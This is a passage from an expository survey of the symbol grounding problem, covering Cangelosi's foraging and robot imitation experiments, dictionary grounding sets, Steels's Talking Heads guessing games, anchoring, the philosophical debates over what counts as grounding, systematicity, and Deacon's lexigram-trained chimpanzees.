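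Each generation had 100 foragers, and the best 20 had five offspring each. The offspring inherited nothing their parents had learned. For 200 generations the foragers learned only to eat and mark, by trial and correction. After that, they also had a second stage of 2,000 actions in which they learned when to return. The toilers learned this from the mushrooms' features, as before. The thieves had only another forager's calls to learn from, so they learned that returning goes with EAT and MARK together, much as "zebra" goes with "horse" and "stripes".

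The best thieves returned to an average of 54.7 of the right mushrooms, compared with 44.1 for the best toilers. When Cangelosi and Harnad started a population with 50 of each, the thieves replaced the toilers completely in fewer than ten generations.

The set-up favours the thieves in several ways. The calls leave out the three irrelevant features, so a thief has nothing to filter out. Mushrooms are plentiful, so a forager loses nothing by calling. The thieves also receive corrections when they act wrongly, as the toilers do, so they don't learn from hearsay alone. The experiment is good evidence that names are easier to learn from than raw features once somebody has grounded the names. It is weaker evidence about how language began, and Cangelosi and Harnad asked whether results from such a tiny world would hold at human scale.

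Thieves also depend on toil, because if no forager had learned EAT and MARK from real mushrooms, the calls would not have been connected to mushrooms, and a forager that relied on them would have learned nothing useful.

### New combinations of colour and shape

The networks that learned "symmetric" had already been shown every picture in the test. Riga, Cangelosi and Greco (2004), in *Symbol Grounding Transfer with Hybrid Self-Organizing/Supervised Neural Networks*, ran a larger test with new pictures. Their objects were squares, crosses and groups of four dots, in red, green or blue, and each could appear in nine positions, which made 81 pictures. They used 54 for training and kept back 27 that showed new combinations of colour and shape.

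The networks first grouped the training pictures by similarity, without any labels. Next they learned the names of the colours and shapes, and got all of them right. Finally they received descriptions such as "Red & Square = DAX", including some of objects they had never seen. Riga and his colleagues then showed 30 networks the 27 new pictures, and the networks gave the right name 89.7% of the time.

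To do this, the network had to treat colour and shape as separate parts that could occur in new combinations, rather than memorise whole objects. This is a small first step towards systematicity, because every object had exactly one colour and one shape, and every description combined them in the same way.

### Robots that learn actions from descriptions

In *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer*, Cangelosi and Riga (2006) studied actions instead of pictures. They used a physics simulator to model two robots, each with a torso, two jointed arms and four wheels. One robot demonstrated actions that the researchers had programmed. The other had a neural network and learned by imitation.

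The learner first copied eight basic actions while receiving their names: opening, closing and lifting each arm, and moving forward and backward. It then learned five new actions from descriptions alone, such as "GRAB is CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM". Three more descriptions, such as "CARRY is MOVE_FORWARD and GRAB", used these new words.

The robot learned GRAB in four steps:

1. The network received CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and produced the forces for that action. The robot did not move, but it stored the forces.
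2. The network received GRAB, and the learning algorithm adjusted its connections so that its output came closer to the stored forces.
3. The network received CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM, and the robot stored those forces.
4. The network received GRAB again and learned to produce the second set of forces as well.

In effect, the robot rehearsed the old actions and used the rehearsals to teach itself the new one. Cangelosi and Riga measured the error in the learner's final posture as the root mean square difference between its joint angles and the demonstrator's. Averaged over ten repetitions, the error was 0.08 for the basic actions, 0.05 for the five actions built from them and 0.09 for the last three. The learner matched the demonstrator's path to the final posture less closely, especially in the actions it had learned from descriptions.

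The design of the network helped a great deal. Cangelosi and Riga divided its hidden units into four groups, each connected to its own pair of motors, because earlier work had found this necessary. Learning to close the right arm therefore didn't disturb what the network had just learned about the left. A description that combined opening the left arm with closing it would have given the same motors opposite targets.

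The software also discarded the words "is" and "and" before the descriptions reached the network. They had no effect on what the robot learned, because it could combine the parts only by doing both at once. The robot could carry an object because its arms and wheels can work at the same time, but no description could have taught it to close its arms and then drive off. Cangelosi reports that versions of the system handled definitions of four words and transferred grounding through up to three levels, though these longer chains have the same kind of links.

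### Accepting, using and counting

Words like "accept" and "use" are harder to ground because they don't name a single movement. *A Review of Abstract Concept Learning in Embodied Agents and Robots* (Cangelosi and Stramandinoli, 2018) describes experiments in which a simulated iCub, a humanoid research robot, learned such words from descriptions. It began with seven basic actions: "push", "pull", "grasp", "release", "smile", "frown" and a neutral face. From these it learned "give", "pick" and "receive", which was described as "push, grasp and pull". It then learned "reject", "keep" and "accept", which was described as "receive and smile".

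Because this network was recurrent, with its earlier states feeding into its later ones, it could handle actions in sequence. This was an advance on the robot that could only do two things at once. But the descriptions leave out most of what the words mean to people. A robot that reaches out, grasps a parcel and pulls it closer makes the same movements whether someone is offering the parcel or trying to hold on to it. "Receive" requires a giver, which a list of the robot's own movements cannot include, and people can accept things without smiling.

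In further experiments, the iCub learned "use" and "make". It first learned to recognise tools such as a knife and a brush, and to build actions out of simpler ones, such as cutting from a push and a pull repeated several times. Next it learned phrases such as "cut with a knife", and then "use a knife". "Use" has no fixed movement, since using a brush is nothing like using a knife, so the robot has to work out the movement from what it knows about the tool. Stramandinoli, Marocco and Cangelosi found that it carried out such commands appropriately. When the words and the object in view conflicted, the robot did whatever suited the object, so seeing the tool apparently affected its movements more than the words did.

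Some abstract words may depend less on descriptions. Cangelosi and Stramandinoli also describe a robot that learned to count. It counted more accurately when it could perceive gestures pointing at each object in turn than when it relied on vision alone. When the gestures kept time with the number words but didn't point at the objects, the robot counted the gestures instead. A word such as "three" may therefore need practice in matching words with things one at a time. Words such as "democracy" are much further from any movement. Cangelosi and Stramandinoli place them at the far end of a scale, and research with these robots had only begun to explore the middle.

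### A dictionary as a map of arrows

Each experiment used a handful of new words. To estimate how far descriptions could go, Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues treated a dictionary as a graph in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008). Each word is a point, and an arrow runs from every word in a definition to the word being defined. For example, "horse" and "stripe" both have arrows to "zebra".

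Here is a complete dictionary of seven words. It takes small words such as "a", "with" and "not" for granted.

| Word | Definition | Arrows come from |
|---|---|---|
| zebra | a horse with stripes | horse, stripe |
| stripe | a long line | long, line |
| line | something long | long |
| long | not short | short |
| short | not long | long |
| horse | like a pony, but not short | pony, short |
| pony | a short horse | short, horse |

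A learner who knows none of the words in a dictionary can't learn any of them from its definitions, because every definition contains another unknown word. The question is how few words the learner must already know to learn all the rest from the definitions.

We can first remove "zebra", because no definition uses it, so knowing it would not help us learn any other word. Then no remaining definition uses "stripe", so we can remove that too, and then "line" for the same reason. Blondin Massé and colleagues call the four remaining words, "long", "short", "horse" and "pony", the kernel.

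The kernel contains two circles. "Long" and "short" define each other, and so do "horse" and "pony". The circles have no word in common, so the learner must know at least two words, one from each. Two are also enough. Suppose the learner knows "long" and "horse". Let U be the set of known words, and let R(U) be U together with every word whose definition uses only words in U. Applying R repeatedly gives:

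- U = {long, horse}
- R(U) adds "short" and "line"
- R(R(U)) adds "stripe" and "pony"
- R(R(R(U))) adds "zebra"

The set {long, horse} is therefore a minimal grounding set, the smallest set of words from which the learner can reach the whole dictionary. There are four such sets, because any choice of one word from each circle works. "Long" and "zebra" would not work. The learner would get as far as "stripe" but could not learn "horse" or "pony", because each requires the other. The method allows learning only in the direction of the arrows, so it rules out working out "horse" from "zebra" by ignoring the stripes, as a clever person might.

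The same reasoning applies to any dictionary that defines all its words. If a circle of definitions contains no known word, the learner can't learn any word in it, because learning the first would require already knowing the one before it. If every circle contains a known word, the learner can keep going until no unknown words are left. At each step, some unknown word must have a definition made entirely of known words. Otherwise every unknown word's definition would contain an unknown word, and tracing these back through a finite dictionary would eventually lead round a circle with no known word in it. A set of words therefore grounds a dictionary exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle of definitions. This proves what Harnad's merry-go-round illustrated, that some words must get their meaning from outside the dictionary.

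### How many words are enough

Finding the smallest set is easy with seven words but very hard with thousands. This is the minimum feedback vertex set problem, and no known method solves it quickly for every graph. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) found minimal sets for two learners' dictionaries. After several days of computing, they also found sets close to minimal for two larger dictionaries.

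| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

In each case, a learner who already knew roughly 1.5% of the words or fewer could in principle learn the rest from definitions. The two learners' dictionaries were supposed to define everything with a fixed vocabulary of 2,000 words. The researchers found that the editors had used words outside that vocabulary, but that a few hundred well-chosen words would have been enough.

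Only some of these few hundred words name things that people can see and touch. Most of each kernel belongs to what Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call the core, where a chain of definitions leads from any word to any other. Between 51% and 84% of each grounding set in the table comes from the core. People learn core words earlier than other words and use them more often, but on average core words are no more concrete than words outside the kernel. A robot with a good camera would therefore still have trouble learning some of the set directly from what it sees.

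Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expected people to learn words through a mix of experience and description throughout their lives. They did not think that children first learn 373 words from experience and then read the dictionary.

The counts also depend on large simplifications, such as the researchers' decision to keep only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech. Even the seven-word dictionary above contains a word with more than one meaning, because a short horse is one that isn't tall, while a short line is one that isn't long. Blondin Massé and colleagues give a worse case from the Longman dictionary, which defines "dominant" as "the fifth note of a musical scale of eight notes". The dictionary lists 16 meanings of "scale" and four of "dominant", and neither word has its most common meaning here. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of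 Abstract Meaning* (2025) reports that dictionaries that mark the intended meaning of every word are still not available in practice.

### Where the stripes are

A more serious simplification is to ignore how the words in a definition fit together. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues treated each definition as an unordered collection of content words, leaving out grammar and words such as "of" and "with". Most of the experiments with networks and robots did much the same. Riga and colleagues said that their networks combined words only with an implicit "and", and that they planned to add other ways of combining them later.

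Harnad's own example shows what this omits. "Horse and stripes" does not say that the stripes are on the horse. A brown horse standing behind a striped deckchair would set off both detectors, and a learner with only the string "horse & stripes" would call the scene a zebra. Logicians avoid this by using a variable for the object:

- zebra(x) = horse(x) and striped(x)

Because x is the same in both parts, the striped thing has to be the horse. In the deckchair scene, one object is a horse and another is striped, so the definition doesn't apply. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad tested their networks on striped horses, so a network that merely detected a horse shape and stripes anywhere in the picture would have passed.

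An engineer could fix this for zebras by separating the picture into objects and running both detectors on one object at a time. That works for any word that means "a thing with these properties", but not for a word whose definition relates one thing to another. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues explain the German word "Schadenfreude" as "feeling glee at another's misfortune". If we keep only "feeling", "glee", "another" and "misfortune", the words fit the person suffering the misfortune as well as the person enjoying it.

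The arrows between words can make learning from definitions look easier than it is, because they don't show how a definition combines its words. The definition of "grandparent" as "a parent of a parent" contains one content word, so the graph has a single arrow, from "parent" to "grandparent". A human reader who knows "parent" can learn "grandparent" from this definition, but only because the reader also understands "of" and knows that the second parent is the child of the first. The 373 words in the Cambridge set are enough for someone who already knows how to read a definition. A robot that had detectors for all 373 but could combine them only with "and" could not tell a grandparent from a parent.

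## What different authors mean by symbol grounding

Almost everyone who writes about symbol grounding agrees that symbols need a connection with the world, but authors differ over what counts as a symbol, what it must connect with, and whether the system that uses it must also experience understanding. In 2008 the AI researcher Luc Steels announced that the problem was solved, but Bringsjord (2015) titled his paper *The symbol grounding problem ... remains unsolved*. To assess either claim, we need to know what its author would accept as a solution.

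### Symbols that hold an address and symbols that carry meaning

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, says much of the confusion arose because computer scientists took over the word "symbol" in the late 1950s. In a programming language such as Lisp, a symbol is an address in memory that points to a structure containing a printed name and perhaps a value or a function. Steels calls these c-symbols, with "c" for computer science. A Lisp program can create hundreds of thousands of them. Using them doesn't commit the programmer to a theory of the mind, and a programmer could even build a neural network with them.

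Steels calls the other kind m-symbols, with "m" for meaning. The word "ball" is an m-symbol when somebody uses it to ask for a ball. An m-symbol is linked to an object and to a concept that applies to the object. When the user also has a method for deciding whether the concept applies, such as a classifier that works on camera data, Steels calls the symbol grounded. He thinks perception will never ground words like "serendipity" and "holy water", and he leaves them out of his claim.

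Steels's distinction between c-symbols and m-symbols clears up some misunderstandings, but it doesn't answer Harnad's question. In these terms, Harnad was asking how a c-symbol could become part of an m-symbol.

Paul Vogt, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Steels, follows Peirce in defining a symbol as a form, a meaning and a referent (*Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots*, 2001). A symbol is therefore connected to the world by definition and cannot be ungrounded. Someone still has to construct the relation between the three parts, which Vogt says "remains a hard problem". In *The physical symbol grounding problem* (2002), he describes the result as a coupling of an agent's sensing and movement with its environment.

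### Steels's demand that robots make their own meanings

Robots had symbols for real objects, by Newell's definition, in the early 1970s. One of them, Shakey, could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. It perceived the room, built a model of it, analysed the sentence and planned a route. Steels doesn't count this as a solution to the symbol grounding problem, because Shakey's designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" would mean for the robot and programmed it in.

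Steels counts robots as solving the symbol grounding problem only if they create the words, the categories behind them and the links to the world themselves. This requirement is close to Taddeo and Floridi's zero semantical commitment condition. It rules out robots that learn from labelled examples, since people still supply the examples and the words. It also rules out CLIP and the models trained on children's head-camera videos.

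His team tried to meet it in the Talking Heads experiment, which Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, describe. Pairs of steerable cameras in Paris, Brussels, Tokyo and other cities faced white boards with coloured shapes on them. Software agents travelled between the sites over the internet and took control of the cameras when they arrived. They began with no categories and no words, and built up both by playing a guessing game:

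1. Two agents look at the same board. Each divides its picture into objects and measures their colour, size and position.
2. The speaker picks one object, the topic, and finds a category that fits it and none of the others. If it has no such category, it creates one.
3. The speaker sends the hearer its word for the category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random letters.
4. The hearer looks up the word and turns its camera towards the object that fits best.
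5. If that object is the topic, both agents strengthen the link they used between word and category, and weaken competing links. If not, both weaken the link they used. The speaker then points at the topic, and the hearer stores a guess at what the word meant.

The first run lasted four months in 1999. Just under 2,000 agents played 400,000 games and created 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but they mostly used about 100 words, with meanings such as "left", "green" and "large". For a long time the word "bozopite" had two competing meanings, large in area and wide, because large shapes are usually wide as well. One meaning became standard after the agents had encountered enough shapes that were large but narrow. This process could not have distinguished Quine's rabbit from its attached parts, since no board could show one without the other.

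The experiment relied on people more than Steels's demand suggests. Members of the public could teach words to their agents through a website. Steels and his colleagues also programmed the agents with the rules of the game and a willingness to cooperate, and gave them all similar senses.

### Agreeing on colours

Steels and Belpaeme's *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* examined what communication between agents adds to perceptual grounding. They simulated ten agents that received measurements of real colour samples. Each game presented four samples from a set of 1,269.

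In one version the agents didn't communicate, and each only had to find a category that distinguished one sample from the other three. After 1,000 games they succeeded almost every time, but they had divided up the colours differently. On a measure that is zero when two agents' categories match exactly, the average difference within a population was between 9.2 and 9.8.

In the other version, the agents also played the guessing game. A new word started with a strength of 0.5. Each success with a word raised its strength by 0.1 and lowered that of its rivals by 0.1, while each failure lowered the word's strength by 0.1. Suppose an agent has two words for the same blue, "wabado" and "bolima", both at 0.5. One success with "wabado" changes the strengths to 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent will use "wabado" next time, which gives that word another chance to gain strength. Small chance events early on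 therefore decide which word a whole population adopts.

Communication success rose to about 90% over 10,000 games, and the difference between agents in the same population fell to between 0.30 and 0.55. Separate populations still ended up with different categories. The agents needed language to reach a shared way of dividing the colours, because the colour samples and the agents' senses allowed more than one way.

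In his 2008 chapter, Steels described a version in which humanoid robots walk up to a table of colour samples. He reported almost total success and concluded that "we now understand enough to create experiments" in which groups of agents develop grounded symbols by themselves. He was claiming that we know the mechanism, not that any robot had a human vocabulary. He listed tense, mood and the roles of objects in events among the topics for future experiments.

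Steels sets himself a harder standard elsewhere in the same chapter. He discusses a drawing of a double-decker bus by a four-year-old called Monica. The conductor stands in the middle, and the windows get bigger towards the front, probably because a child most wants to sit there. Steels writes that the problem is solved only if we understand, at least in principle, how individuals choose the meanings worth expressing, how they come to take a perspective, and how they combine meanings. In the colour game, agents create the distinctions the game requires, which is a modest version of choosing meanings. For perspective and grammar, he relies on other experiments.

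The Talking Heads did have some combined meanings. For example, "malewina" might mean "high up, at the extreme left and not very red". But no part of the word corresponded to a part of its meaning, so knowing it did not help an agent form a word for "high up, at the extreme left and very red". Harnad (2005) made a broader objection in a commentary on the colour study. He thought colours were unrepresentative of categories in general, and that "language is not merely naming". Steels's agents used words only to indicate objects in front of them, never to learn by description, which Harnad considered the reason language evolved.

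### One robot's contact and two robots' agreement

Vogt tried the guessing game on two small LEGO robots that moved in a space with four lamps at different heights. Each robot had a light sensor at the height of each lamp. He recorded what the robots sensed in 1,000 encounters, then used the recordings to play ten runs of 10,000 games on a PC. The robots ended up referring to the same lamp in just under 80% of games. Guessing would have given 23.5%, and no method could have done much better than 79.5%, because the robots often hadn't detected the same lamps.

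A lamp looked different from different positions, so each robot formed many categories for it, but the robots usually settled on one or two names. Vogt concluded that communication helps with grounding, since the name stays the same when the sensor readings change. His attempts to have the robots physically check whether they meant the same lamp had failed, so he assumed they could do this and had the software compare their readings instead.

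The robots therefore had real contact with the lamps, but part of their agreement came from the software. Physical symbol grounding is the task of connecting one agent's symbols with things through its own sensors and movements, while social symbol grounding is the task of getting a population to connect the same symbols with the same things. Steels and Belpaeme's silent agents achieved physical grounding for colours, at least in simulation, without social grounding. Agents can also agree on symbols without physical grounding. For example, two weather programs with no sensors could settle on "code 7" for the same typed input, though neither would have any connection with rain.

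### Keeping track of one cup

A robot fetching your cup must keep track of that particular cup, whereas a cup detector responds to any cup. Roboticists call this task anchoring. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, define it as creating and maintaining the correspondence between symbols and percepts (what the sensors deliver) "that refer to the same physical objects". They divide it into three functions called find, track and reacquire. Roughly, the robot must match a symbol with an object, follow the object while it is in view, and locate it again later.

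One of their examples is an unmanned aircraft that watches traffic. Suppose it is following a red car, the car goes under a bridge, and two red cars come out. A perfect detector for red cars would respond to both. To tell which one it had been following, the aircraft would need to use the first car's speed and direction, or a scratch on its roof.

Vogt argued that his robots' names were well anchored because the robots kept using each name for the same lamp even when their sensor readings changed many times. But each lamp was at a different height, so recognising the kind of lamp was enough to recognise the individual lamp. Two identical lamps would have been a better test of anchoring.

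### Grounding in documents, pictures and rooms

Cagle and Shannon point out in *What Does Grounding Really Mean?* that "grounding" in the AI industry usually means tying a model's output to a fact it can retrieve, with a citation. For example, a museum's chatbot might look up the opening hours on the museum's website before it replies. This makes a false answer less likely, but it only connects the chatbot's words to more words, so by Harnad's standard they are still ungrounded, like words defined only by other words in a dictionary. Falsehood and lack of meaning are also different faults, since a visitor who knows what "Monday" means can still be wrong about whether the museum opens on Mondays.

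Computer vision researchers use "grounding" for finding the part of a picture that a phrase describes, such as "the dog on the left". In robotics it can mean connecting an instruction with the robot's surroundings, so that "put the cup in the sink" leads to a particular cup and to movements the arm can make. Roy (2005) used the word in a sense close to the robotics one, for the process of connecting words with the physical world, and complained that language-processing textbooks made no serious attempt at it.

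The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière sort such uses into five kinds in *The Vector Grounding Problem*:

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation with the thing in the world that it is about.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word with perception and action. For "dog", Travis, in *Could a Language Model Know What a Dog Is?*, includes the sights, sounds and smells of dogs and the tug on a leash.
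- **Relational grounding** connects representations with one another, through inferences or patterns of use.
- **Communicative grounding** is the process in which speakers adjust their words to each other until they have common ground.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects a representation with a store of knowledge, such as a database or a collection of texts.

The museum's chatbot has epistemic grounding, and the guessing games add communicative grounding to the agents' contact with shapes and colours. Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's problem. Cojocariu (2026) summarises their reasons in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*. The other kinds link representations only to each other, presuppose the meaning they are supposed to establish, or rely on something else that itself needs grounding.

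Sensorimotor grounding is separate from referential grounding, even though Harnad relied on the senses, because a stored image of a dog is one more state inside the system, and something still has to make it an image of dogs. Mollo and Millière conclude that neither a body nor training on pictures is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. For them, it depends on whether a system's internal states have the right causal and historical relations to the world. They think that some language models trained only on text might have these relations, especially after further training on people's ratings of their answers, and that some vision-language models might not. Cojocariu agrees that only referential grounding connects a system to things in the world, but argues that the problem remains unsolved for language models.

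### Whether the system has to experience understanding

Mollo and Millière don't claim that a grounded model understands anything. Steels also leaves out experience, and he answers Searle by comparing grounding with money. We explain money by agreements, laws and banks, not by the metal in the coins, and money kept working when the euro replaced the franc and the lira. Steels wants the same kind of explanation for symbols. If Searle is right that meaning depends on the biochemistry of brains, we can't learn anything about it from experiments with robots.

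In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2015) proposes separating an "easy" problem of grounding from a "hard" one. The easy problem is to explain what meaning does and reproduce it in artificial agents. The hard problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning at all, which Müller thinks involves the experience of understanding. He considers only the easy problem urgent. He models the distinction on David Chalmers's, between the "easy" problem of explaining what a conscious mind can do and the "hard" problem of explaining why it has experiences.

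By this division, Steels has a partial answer to the easy problem and none to the hard one. Müller grants that the robots model part of what linguistic communication does, but adds that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk. He also asks for whom a successful game is a success. The programmers decided that pointing at the right sample would count as success, and they chose the settings that led the robots to do it.

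This objection is stronger than the remark about milk because it also concerns the easy problem. Müller argues that goals aren't enough for meaning, since plants have them, but that a system without goals can't use a symbol rightly or wrongly. He thinks Taddeo and Floridi's condition fails for this reason. If their robot is trying to achieve something, it has a built-in standard of success, which they criticised in other people's robots. Otherwise, it has no more meaning than a sunflower that turns towards the sun.

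Steels has reason to take goals seriously, because he writes that something is meaningful if it matters in some way, for example for survival or for keeping a job. The difference between two blues matters to his robots only because a program raises or lowers a score, whereas Harnad's mushroom eaters fall ill when they make a mistake, regardless of any score. Müller mentions a stricter view, held by Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, that machines like Steels's have no desires and no life to lose, and so lack the right organisation for meaning.

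### Two robots and ten objects

Suppose two robots with cameras and arms share a kitchen that contains ten objects, each of a different kind. They started without words and settled on ten names through guessing games. Each robot now produces the right name when it sees an object and touches the right object when it receives a name. They have no other words and never combine these ten. The verdicts below come from applying each author's definition to this case.

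| Author | Are the ten words grounded? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Newell | Yes, in the sense that they designate the objects | Given a word, the robot acts on the object |
| Searle | No | The robots run a program, and the cameras only give it more symbols |
| Harnad | As names, yes; as a symbol system, no | The robots can pick out the objects but can't form statements about them |
| Steels | Yes | The robots made the words and categories themselves and use them successfully |
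| Vogt | Yes | Each word has a form, a meaning and a referent |
| Coradeschi and Saffiotti | The case doesn't settle whether they are anchored | The robots might lose track of their own cup if someone put a second one next to it |
| Taddeo and Floridi | Probably not | The designers built in a standard of success |
| Müller | Partly, for the easy problem | The robots reproduce some of what meaning does, and the hard problem is untouched |
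| *The Vector Grounding Problem* | Yes, if the robots' internal states have the right causal history | Reference to the objects is what matters, and agreement between the robots isn't required |

A small change to the robots can reverse some of these verdicts. If an engineer had trained both robots on labelled photographs of the ten objects, they would behave as they do now, but Steels would no longer say their symbols were grounded. Harnad still would, because his tests concern what the robots can do now. If one robot broke down, the other would keep its physical links with the objects but have no other robot to agree with.

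Training the robots on more objects would not change Harnad's second verdict, because even with a thousand names they still could not report that the cup is in the sink, or that it isn't. Steels left such reports to later experiments when he called the problem solved. Cangelosi thought that announcing a solution made symbol grounding look unimportant.

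## Cangelosi's argument that labels do not make a symbol system

Cangelosi agreed with Steels that robots had come a long way in tying names to things and in settling on shared names. But he thought researchers had hardly begun to explain how names come to combine into statements. He first put this to his colleagues in October 2009 in the AMD Newsletter (2009), a bulletin for people who build robots that develop in stages, as children do. His piece was titled "The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved: Or Maybe Not?" and asked for replies. A longer version, Cangelosi (2011), *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, divides the problem into three sub-problems:

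1. How can an agent link its symbols to objects, events and its own internal states?
2. How can it create relations among its symbols, and so get from a set of indices to a symbol system?
3. How can a society of agents develop a shared set of symbols?

In all three cases, the agent has to do this without a person making the links for it. Cangelosi judged that researchers had made much progress on the first and third sub-problems. His main example was the Talking Heads, whose agents formed their own categories and agreed on words for them. He wrote that the second had "not really been solved at all". He also asked why, if the whole problem was solved, nobody had built a robot that learns language as a child does.

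### The argument in steps

Cangelosi's article is only a few pages long and leaves some of the reasoning implicit. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. In a symbol system, symbols combine by rules, and the combinations have systematic meanings. This is part of Harnad's definition.
2. A label that an agent produces whenever its object is present is only an index. Links to other symbols are what make it a symbol.
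3. Learning more labels, or agreeing on them with others, doesn't create those links.
4. An agent that has solved the first and third sub-problems may therefore still lack a symbol system.
5. Existing robots either had little or no grammar, or had grammatical categories that their designers built in.
6. So nobody had yet shown how an agent could develop a grounded symbol system by itself.

Cangelosi credits the second step to Peirce, but Peirce did not require a symbol to have links with other symbols. He held that a symbol works through usage. Angelo Loula, João Queiroz and Ricardo Gudwin, who later replied to Cangelosi, had simulated creatures that warn each other of predators. At first, a creature that hears an alarm call looks around for the predator. Later it flees at once, because it associates the call itself with the predator. The researchers counted this later use as symbolic in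 Peirce's sense, although the creatures never combined their calls.

The argument doesn't need Peirce, because Harnad's definition of a symbol system already excludes a set of separate names. The third step doesn't depend on that definition, because it concerns what a set of labels can't do, whatever we call it. Without this step, a critic could object that the conclusion is true by definition and matters only to people who care about the word "symbol".

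### A cup on a ball and a ball on a cup

Suppose a robot has perfect detectors for "cup", "ball" and "on". It looks at a ball resting on the rim of a cup and produces all three labels. Then someone turns the cup upside down and balances it on the ball. The robot looks again and produces the same three labels:

- ball on cup → {ball, cup, on}
- cup on ball → {ball, cup, on}

Any process that receives only these labels gets the same input both times, so it can't tell which scene the robot saw. Better detectors wouldn't help, since the robot's detectors already make no mistakes. The camera images do differ, and the robot might well learn to lift the ball first in one scene and the cup first in the other. The difference is lost only when the robot turns the images into labels.

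An engineer could add a label for each arrangement, such as "tovu" for a ball on a cup and "rembi" for a cup on a ball. This works for two objects, but the number of arrangements grows much faster than the number of objects. With n kinds of object, there are n(n − 1) ways to place one kind on another and n(n − 1)(n − 2) possible stacks of three different kinds.

| Kinds of object | "X is on Y" | "X is on Y, and Y is on Z" |
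|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 720 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 970,200 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 997,002,000 |

These figures are for a single relation. "Under", "beside" and "inside" would each add the same number of statements, and "not" would double the total. A robot that used a separate label for each arrangement would need examples of every arrangement. "Tovu" also has no part that means "ball", so knowing it wouldn't help the robot describe a ball on a box.

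People avoid this by treating "on" as a relation with two roles, one for the thing on top and one for the thing underneath. To do the same, the robot has to see which object fills which role and mark the roles in what it says. English marks them by word order, putting the name of the thing on top before "on", while some languages use word endings. The robot also needs a rule that covers every pair of names: "X on Y" is true of a scene if X names one object, Y names another, and the first rests on the second. Once it has the rule, a robot that learns "box" from pictures of single boxes can immediately report a box on a cup, or a cup on a box.

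A network can learn when a relational word fits a scene without having to work out which object plays which role. Cangelosi's 2005 paper describes a network that he built with Kenny Coventry and others to choose among "over", "under", "above" and "below". Given films of a teapot pouring water into a cup, it rated the four words much as people did. It also predicted people's ratings of films that stopped before the water landed. But the teapot was always the object to be located, and the cup was always the reference point. The network could therefore rate how well "over" suited a teapot and a cup without having to work out which was over which.

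The second sub-problem is harder than the phrase "symbol-to-symbol relations" suggests. The toy machine already relates its tokens K, L and M by a rule that depends on their order, but none of them is grounded. The robot needs relations among its words that match relations among the things it sees, so it has to ground the two roles of "on" as well as the names that fill them.

### Why understanding one sentence brings another with it

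Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that human thought always has systematicity. They pointed out that no native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrasebook might, having memorised whole sentences without knowing what the parts contribute. Native speakers who understand one sentence also understand related ones, and Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this needed an explanation.

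Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone able to think "John loves the girl" can also think "the girl loves John" because the two thoughts contain the same parts, put together by the same rule. They argued that neural networks don't explain this, since an engineer can build a network with a unit for the first thought and none for the second as easily as a network with both. If the engineer makes the network systematic by giving it parts and rules, they said, it becomes another way of running a symbol system.

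Paul Smolensky replied by showing how a network could keep track of roles without a separate unit for each sentence. The idea works for the cup and the ball. Write each object and each role as a short list of numbers:

- cup = (1, 0) and ball = (0, 1)
- top = (1, 0) and bottom = (0, 1)

Adding the two objects gives (1, 1) for both scenes, which is the robot's original difficulty. Smolensky's method first multiplies every number in an object's list by every number in the list for its role, and only then adds:

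- cup on ball = cup × top + ball × bottom = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- ball on cup = ball × top + cup × bottom = (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

The results differ, and the same method works for any new object. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that showing that a network can be systematic doesn't explain why people always are. It is fair to expect a theory of the mind to explain this, but symbol systems don't fully do so either, since a programmer can write a rule that accepts "cup on ball" and rejects "ball on cup".

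Smolensky's method shows that networks can represent relations, and someone who only wants to build a robot can be satisfied with that possibility. But the method doesn't solve Cangelosi's second sub-problem, because Smolensky supplied the roles himself. The robot would still have to discover that scenes described by "on" have a top and a bottom object, and which is which.

### Chimpanzees that sorted names

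The anthropologist Terrence Deacon argued in *The Symbolic Species* (1997) that animals can learn labels without learning a symbol system, and that getting from one to the other takes a different kind of learning. His main evidence came from Sherman and Austin, two chimpanzees that Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues taught to use lexigrams, keys marked with abstract shapes.

In Deacon's account, the chimpanzees began with two lexigrams that worked like verbs and four for foods and drinks. One verb was for getting solid food from a dispenser, and the other was for getting a drink. Six lexigrams make 30 ordered pairs, of which only four were correct, one for each item. The trainers taught each correct pair separately. But when the animals had to choose among everything they had learned, some kept repeating the latest pair and others strung all the lexigrams together. They had learned which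 combinations brought a reward, but not which to avoid. The trainers then taught them that too, over a long series of trials. Afterwards, Sherman and Austin could fit the lexigram for a new food into the pattern with few errors or none.

Deacon takes this as the moment when indices became symbols. Before it, the chimpanzees connected each lexigram only with what usually came with it. Afterwards, they also relied on relations among the lexigrams, so they could fit a new one into the relations they already knew.

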